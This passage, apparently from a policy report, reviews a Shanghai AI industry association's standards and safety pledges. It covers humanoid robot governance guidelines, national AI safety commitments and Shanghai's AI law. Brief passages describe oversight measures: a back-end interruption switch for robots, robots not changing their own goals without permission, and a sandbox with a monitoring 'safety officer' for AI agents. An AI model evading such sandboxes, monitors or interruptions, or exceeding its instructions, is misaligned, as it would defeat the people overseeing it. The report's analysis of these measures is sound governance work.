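A group standard can also become a national or international one. The association's rules encourage this, and the city's task list for AI standards includes finding ways to speed up the process. National standards can also shape group standards, as in the medical draft, whose chapter on basic abilities draws on two national standards for large models. According to the city quality group's *2026年上海市质量工作要点* (2026), Shanghai also wants to explore mutual recognition of group standards with neighbouring provinces. The standards would then be recognised in more places but would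 still be voluntary.

The association has a financial reason to get city departments to use its standards. The city market regulator's 2026 fund supports a group standard only if a city department has adopted it, and the applicant must supply a document proving the adoption. A successful application would therefore be good evidence that a standard is used, but no successful application by the association is known.

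The association's best outside recognition so far came in October 2025, when the market regulator and two other bodies named its embodied-intelligence guidelines one of the city's ten best cases of group standards. The regulator's *关于公布2025年度上海市团体标准典型案例的通知* (2025) explains that associations nominated themselves and that experts considered, among other things, the results of applying each standard. It does not give the number of companies that used the guidelines or describe what changed as a result. The association was not on the 2024 list, which included a standard on automated tunnelling machines from its rival SAITA.

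The drafters said the same guidelines needed revising because of gaps they had found while putting them into practice, which also suggests some use. The association's template has a line for the first organizations to apply a standard, which would make use easier to trace, but it is blank in both the medical and the museum drafts.

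## Self-regulation and safety pledges

A group standard sets out how companies should build or test something, while a pledge is a company's promise about how it will behave. The value of a pledge depends on who signed it, what they promised and must disclose, who checks compliance, and what happens if someone breaks it. A pledge with no named signatories binds nobody in particular, and a company can break its promise unnoticed without disclosure or outside checks.

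The association has no known self-discipline convention (自律公约) that covers its whole membership and names the companies that signed. The law requires it to strengthen self-regulation, but it could try to meet that duty through standards or training instead of a convention. It is unclear whether its committees for the metaverse, medical AI and financial AI have adopted rules for their own fields.

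No signed text clearly matches the initiatives the association claims in its Fudan profile. The best-documented rules of conduct that the association has put its name to are a set of guidelines on humanoid robots.

### The humanoid robot guidelines

The *Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance* came out on 6 July 2024 at WAIC's law forum. The Shanghai Law Society led the drafting, according to China Electronics News (2024). Four other bodies signed alongside it: the association, the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, a national and local innovation center for humanoid robots, and a research base of the Shanghai courts in Jiading district.

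No account credits the association with any part of the text, though it may have commented on drafts. The forum's agenda listed a six-minute presentation of the guidelines by Shi Weidong, a vice-president of the Law Society. Just before that, the association's Zhong Junhao was scheduled to speak on an industry panel with executives from JD.com, Tencent and Baidu and an American lawyer.

The five signatories represent a limited part of the industry. Zhong runs the offices of two of them, the association and the standardization committee. The innovation center was the only robot maker among the first signatories. The company behind it dates from December 2023 and had unveiled a full-sized humanoid, Qinglong, at the same WAIC two days earlier.

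The guidelines have 30 articles, and the ones on safety range from broad principles to a few practical measures. Article 3 bars humanoid robots from threatening human safety and requires their design and use to protect human dignity. Article 6 also bars them from endangering people's lives, dignity or freedom. Under Article 19, a robot should follow preset rules when carrying out its tasks and must not change its goals or methods without permission.

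In general terms, Article 9 calls for systems to give early warning of danger and respond to emergencies, and Article 21 calls for similar arrangements to stop makers and users from committing crimes with robots. Neither article specifies who should run these systems.

Article 22 is the most concrete. It calls for developers to build in a risk warning and a way to interrupt the robot from the back end, without relying on its user. In the Chinese text, the interruption is for cases where a robot is breaking, or may break, the law or ethical norms and its user cannot control it. The English version is broader because either condition alone is grounds for stepping in.

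Article 22 leaves engineers to settle most of the details, including who may trigger the interruption, how fast it must work, and what the robot should do next. The last point matters because a two-legged robot could fall on someone if it lost power. A technical standard could specify these details, and Article 13 calls for a unified system of standards for humanoid robots.

Article 25 proposes safety assessment and certification during design and manufacture, followed by regular inspections in use. Article 26 calls for a regular *Global Humanoid Robot Safety Assessment Report*, with channels for public comment, but does not specify who would write it. Article 27 calls for user education, partly to prevent unhealthy emotional dependence on robots. One chapter is devoted to growth, including more investment and a "partnership program" for the industry.

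The guidelines have no legal force of their own. Under Article 30, organizations worldwide may sign them, and signatories carry them out voluntarily. The guidelines set no deadlines or penalties and require no reporting or inspections. Article 30 covers only signatories, so the association's signature does not commit its members, and a member robot company that has not signed could ignore Article 22 without breaking a promise.

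Article 18 of Shanghai's humanoid robot governance guidelines says that users should receive training, but does not require developers to provide it. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* overstates this provision by saying that companies developing humanoid robots must train people in ethical and lawful use.

The guidelines could still give the innovation center and the association an early say in any binding rules on humanoid robots. Shi told China Electronics News that the Law Society would seek more signatures, keep improving the text and publish regular updates, to prepare for standardized legal documents. Companies would not have to follow any resulting rules until the city's lawmakers or regulators adopted them.

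### Zhong Junhao on AI agents

The association's most recent known safety statement is about AI agents. In early 2026, many people in China began "raising lobsters", which means running OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a lobster as its icon. Cities such as Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support its use, according to *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026).

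Zhong discussed the trend with *Securities Times* during the developer summit in March 2026. According to gmt8press's English summary, he said that agent technology is still changing quickly and that the industry is exploring as it advances. He said the industry should not abandon the technology for fear of its risks, but should not ignore them either. He wanted to rely on the existing network security management system, build safety into large models, and gradually bring the industry under common norms.

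Zhong's statement is a non-binding policy position. He did not propose a new rule for agents, a test they should pass before release, or a pledge for members. His reliance on network security rules has some merit, because an agent with access to a person's files and accounts creates many of the same dangers as a hacked computer. Those rules fit less well when nobody has broken in and the agent itself misinterprets an instruction or goes beyond it.

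The association is not known to have acted on agent safety after the interview. In April, Xinmin Weekly (2026) reported that people choosing a "lobster" most wanted to know about safety and cost. Zhong's comments to the magazine were about cost. He praised Shanghai's cheap computing and its vouchers for computing power, data and models, and said the city wanted to be one that "understands developers better".

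The safety measure in the same article, the SafeClaw platform, came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It runs agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. A "digital safety officer" monitors the agent during its task for risks such as leaks of sensitive data, and reports them back to it. Yang Chao, a scientist at the laboratory, compared the platform to a tank with high walls that the lobsters cannot escape. The description is the developer's own, and the article gives no test results.

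### The national commitments

The main Chinese safety pledge for AI companies comes from a national body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), founded in 2017. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs its secretariat. The alliance first published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline on 31 May 2019 and invited comments for a month. New America's *Translation* (2019) called the draft's contents "relatively general".

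The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) go further and name 17 companies as first signatories, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and two Shanghai developers, SenseTime and Xiyu, which makes the MiniMax models. The Shanghai association also names six of the signatories (Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and Tencent) as members, so some of its best-known members have made a public safety pledge to a different organization.

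The companies make six commitments:

- They will appoint a person responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use.
- They will test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- They will protect training data and users' data, and watch for "poisoned" data that someone has planted to corrupt a model.
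- They will monitor the security of their hardware and software and prepare for emergencies.
- They will disclose their safety measures and their models' abilities, limits and risks.
- They will study the risks of frontier uses, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as naming a safety lead and publishing the limits of a company's models. Testing is harder to judge because the commitments do not specify which dangers to test for, how hard testers must try, or what result should stop a release. Each company also sets its own "risk baselines", so a company could keep its promises by setting lenient ones.

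CAICT presented an expanded version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and another state research institute took part in the launch. It took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research bodies that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. CAICT did not name the Shanghai association in its statement on the launch.

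The framework keeps the first five commitments almost word for word and adds a seventh, on international cooperation, public education and training. The sixth changes more than the launch statement suggests. The new version commits signatories to assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but it drops the earlier promise to study bias and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. The deleted wording also covered what a system might do without anyone intending it, which falls outside misuse. Companies that signed the 2024 text are still committed to studying bias and uncontrollable elements.

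| | Humanoid robot guidelines | AIIA commitments | CnAISDA framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
| Who signed | Five bodies, one of them a robot maker | 17 companies at first, 22 by January 2026 | A research network launched it; no list of companies |
| Main promises | Safe design, warning systems, a way to interrupt robots | Safety teams, testing, security, openness, research | Much the same, plus misuse and international cooperation |
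| Disclosure | Signatories need not report | Safety measures and models' abilities, limits and risks | Same as the AIIA commitments |
| Who checks | Nobody named | "All stakeholders"; no inspector | "All stakeholders"; CAICT plans tests |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### Disclosure and its critics

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The disclosures contain 43 items on matters such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response, and the alliance has a website for them. They make it possible to compare companies and hold each one to its own statements.

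They do not show that the companies' accounts are true. CAICT's report, published in January 2026, still describes testing as something the industry could do in future to check that disclosures are truthful and the measures work. The academy already has some of the means to do this, as it runs a safety benchmark of over a million test items with more than 30 organizations, and a 2025 update extended its framework to frontier risks. But the report says that the industry has not agreed on test methods or data, which makes results from different testers hard to compare.

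CAICT would be more independent than the companies in checking compliance, but it would not be neutral, because it drafted the commitments, runs the alliance's secretariat and promotes the results abroad. Publishing failed tests would also embarrass companies whose cooperation it needs.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* is more sceptical about the whole effort. It points out that DeepSeek and other important developers were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, the July 2025 framework. It also says that CnAISDA has no staff or budget of its own and has done little of substance about risks on a global scale. It notes that none of the Chinese signatories of an international pledge made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled it.

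The reply to the criticism about DeepSeek is that the framework was a plan for follow-up work, so companies had nothing to sign yet. On this view, the criticism also leaves out that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments.

The reply is right about the signatures. The framework names members of the research network as its initiators and has no list of companies, so a company's absence does not show that it refused. But "work plan" understates the framework, which sets out seven commitments and calls them a code of conduct. The disclosures answer only part of the criticism, because they are the companies' own accounts.

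Based on the Seoul pledge, which Zhipu was then the only Chinese frontier company to have signed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that voluntary commitments can encourage openness and set a minimum that the industry agrees on, but cannot replace regulation. This fits the AIIA commitments well. They have produced named signatories and disclosures, which is more than the Shanghai association's humanoid robot guidelines require, but a company that breaks its commitments risks only its reputation.

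### The West Bund Dialogue

The association is not listed among the founders of Shanghai's other notable safety initiative of 2024, the West Bund Dialogue, a network for discussing AI safety and governance. The network's founding document lists seven lead initiators, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Xuhui district government, and 22 joint initiators, most of them university institutes.

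Huawei, a SenseTime research institute and the research arms of Alibaba and Tencent are also on the list. These companies apparently did not need a trade association to represent them in safety discussions. The dialogue's commitments are regular meetings, shared knowledge, public education and international exchange. One of its principles is to explore responsibilities that are more or less binding depending on the risk, but companies are not asked to accept any in the founding document.

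### What the law requires

City law binds companies in Shanghai whether or not they have signed anything. Article 67 of the 2022 Regulations requires everyone who researches, develops or uses AI to obey the law and observe ethical standards. In it, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress prohibits:

- products and services that endanger state or public security;
- products and services that endanger users' safety or property, or violate their privacy;
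- discrimination against users because of ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief;
- the use of algorithms for price discrimination, consumer fraud, monopoly or unfair competition;
- uses of "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes, that the state forbids;
- anything else that breaks the law or offends public order or good morals.

These are firmer than any of the pledges, though some mostly repeat duties from other laws. They also leave questions open. For example, the item on personal safety protects "a user", so a bystander injured by a humanoid robot might have to rely on the ban on endangering public security or on other law. The humanoid robot guidelines protect people in general but are not legally binding.

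The Regulations have no penalties of their own, so a regulator would presumably have to punish a breach of Article 67 under another law, such as one on consumer protection or personal information. National rules on AI also apply in Shanghai. CAICT's report describes a system of algorithm registration, security assessments and enforcement campaigns, under which companies should complete an assessment and registration before launching a generative AI service.

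Article 66 provides for an expert committee on AI ethics, which the city set up in 2022. Its duties are to work on ethical guidelines, assess the risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety, advise companies and government departments, and encourage companies to set up their own systems for ethical safety. It cannot ban products or fine companies. Shi Weidong, who was to present the humanoid robot guidelines, was also a deputy head of the committee, but the committee did not sign them.

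Article 65 provides for a list of high-risk products and for compliance reviews, which could give the city more control over dangerous products before they cause harm. The reviews are to assess whether a product is necessary, legitimate and controllable. Low- and medium-risk products are treated more lightly, with disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. The article does not define "high-risk" or set out the procedures, so a company cannot tell from the Regulations alone whether its product needs a review or what the review would involve.

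The same article also allows city departments to draw up a list of minor offences in AI development that carry no administrative penalty. The departments are to use criticism, guidance and face-to-face meetings to get companies to comply.
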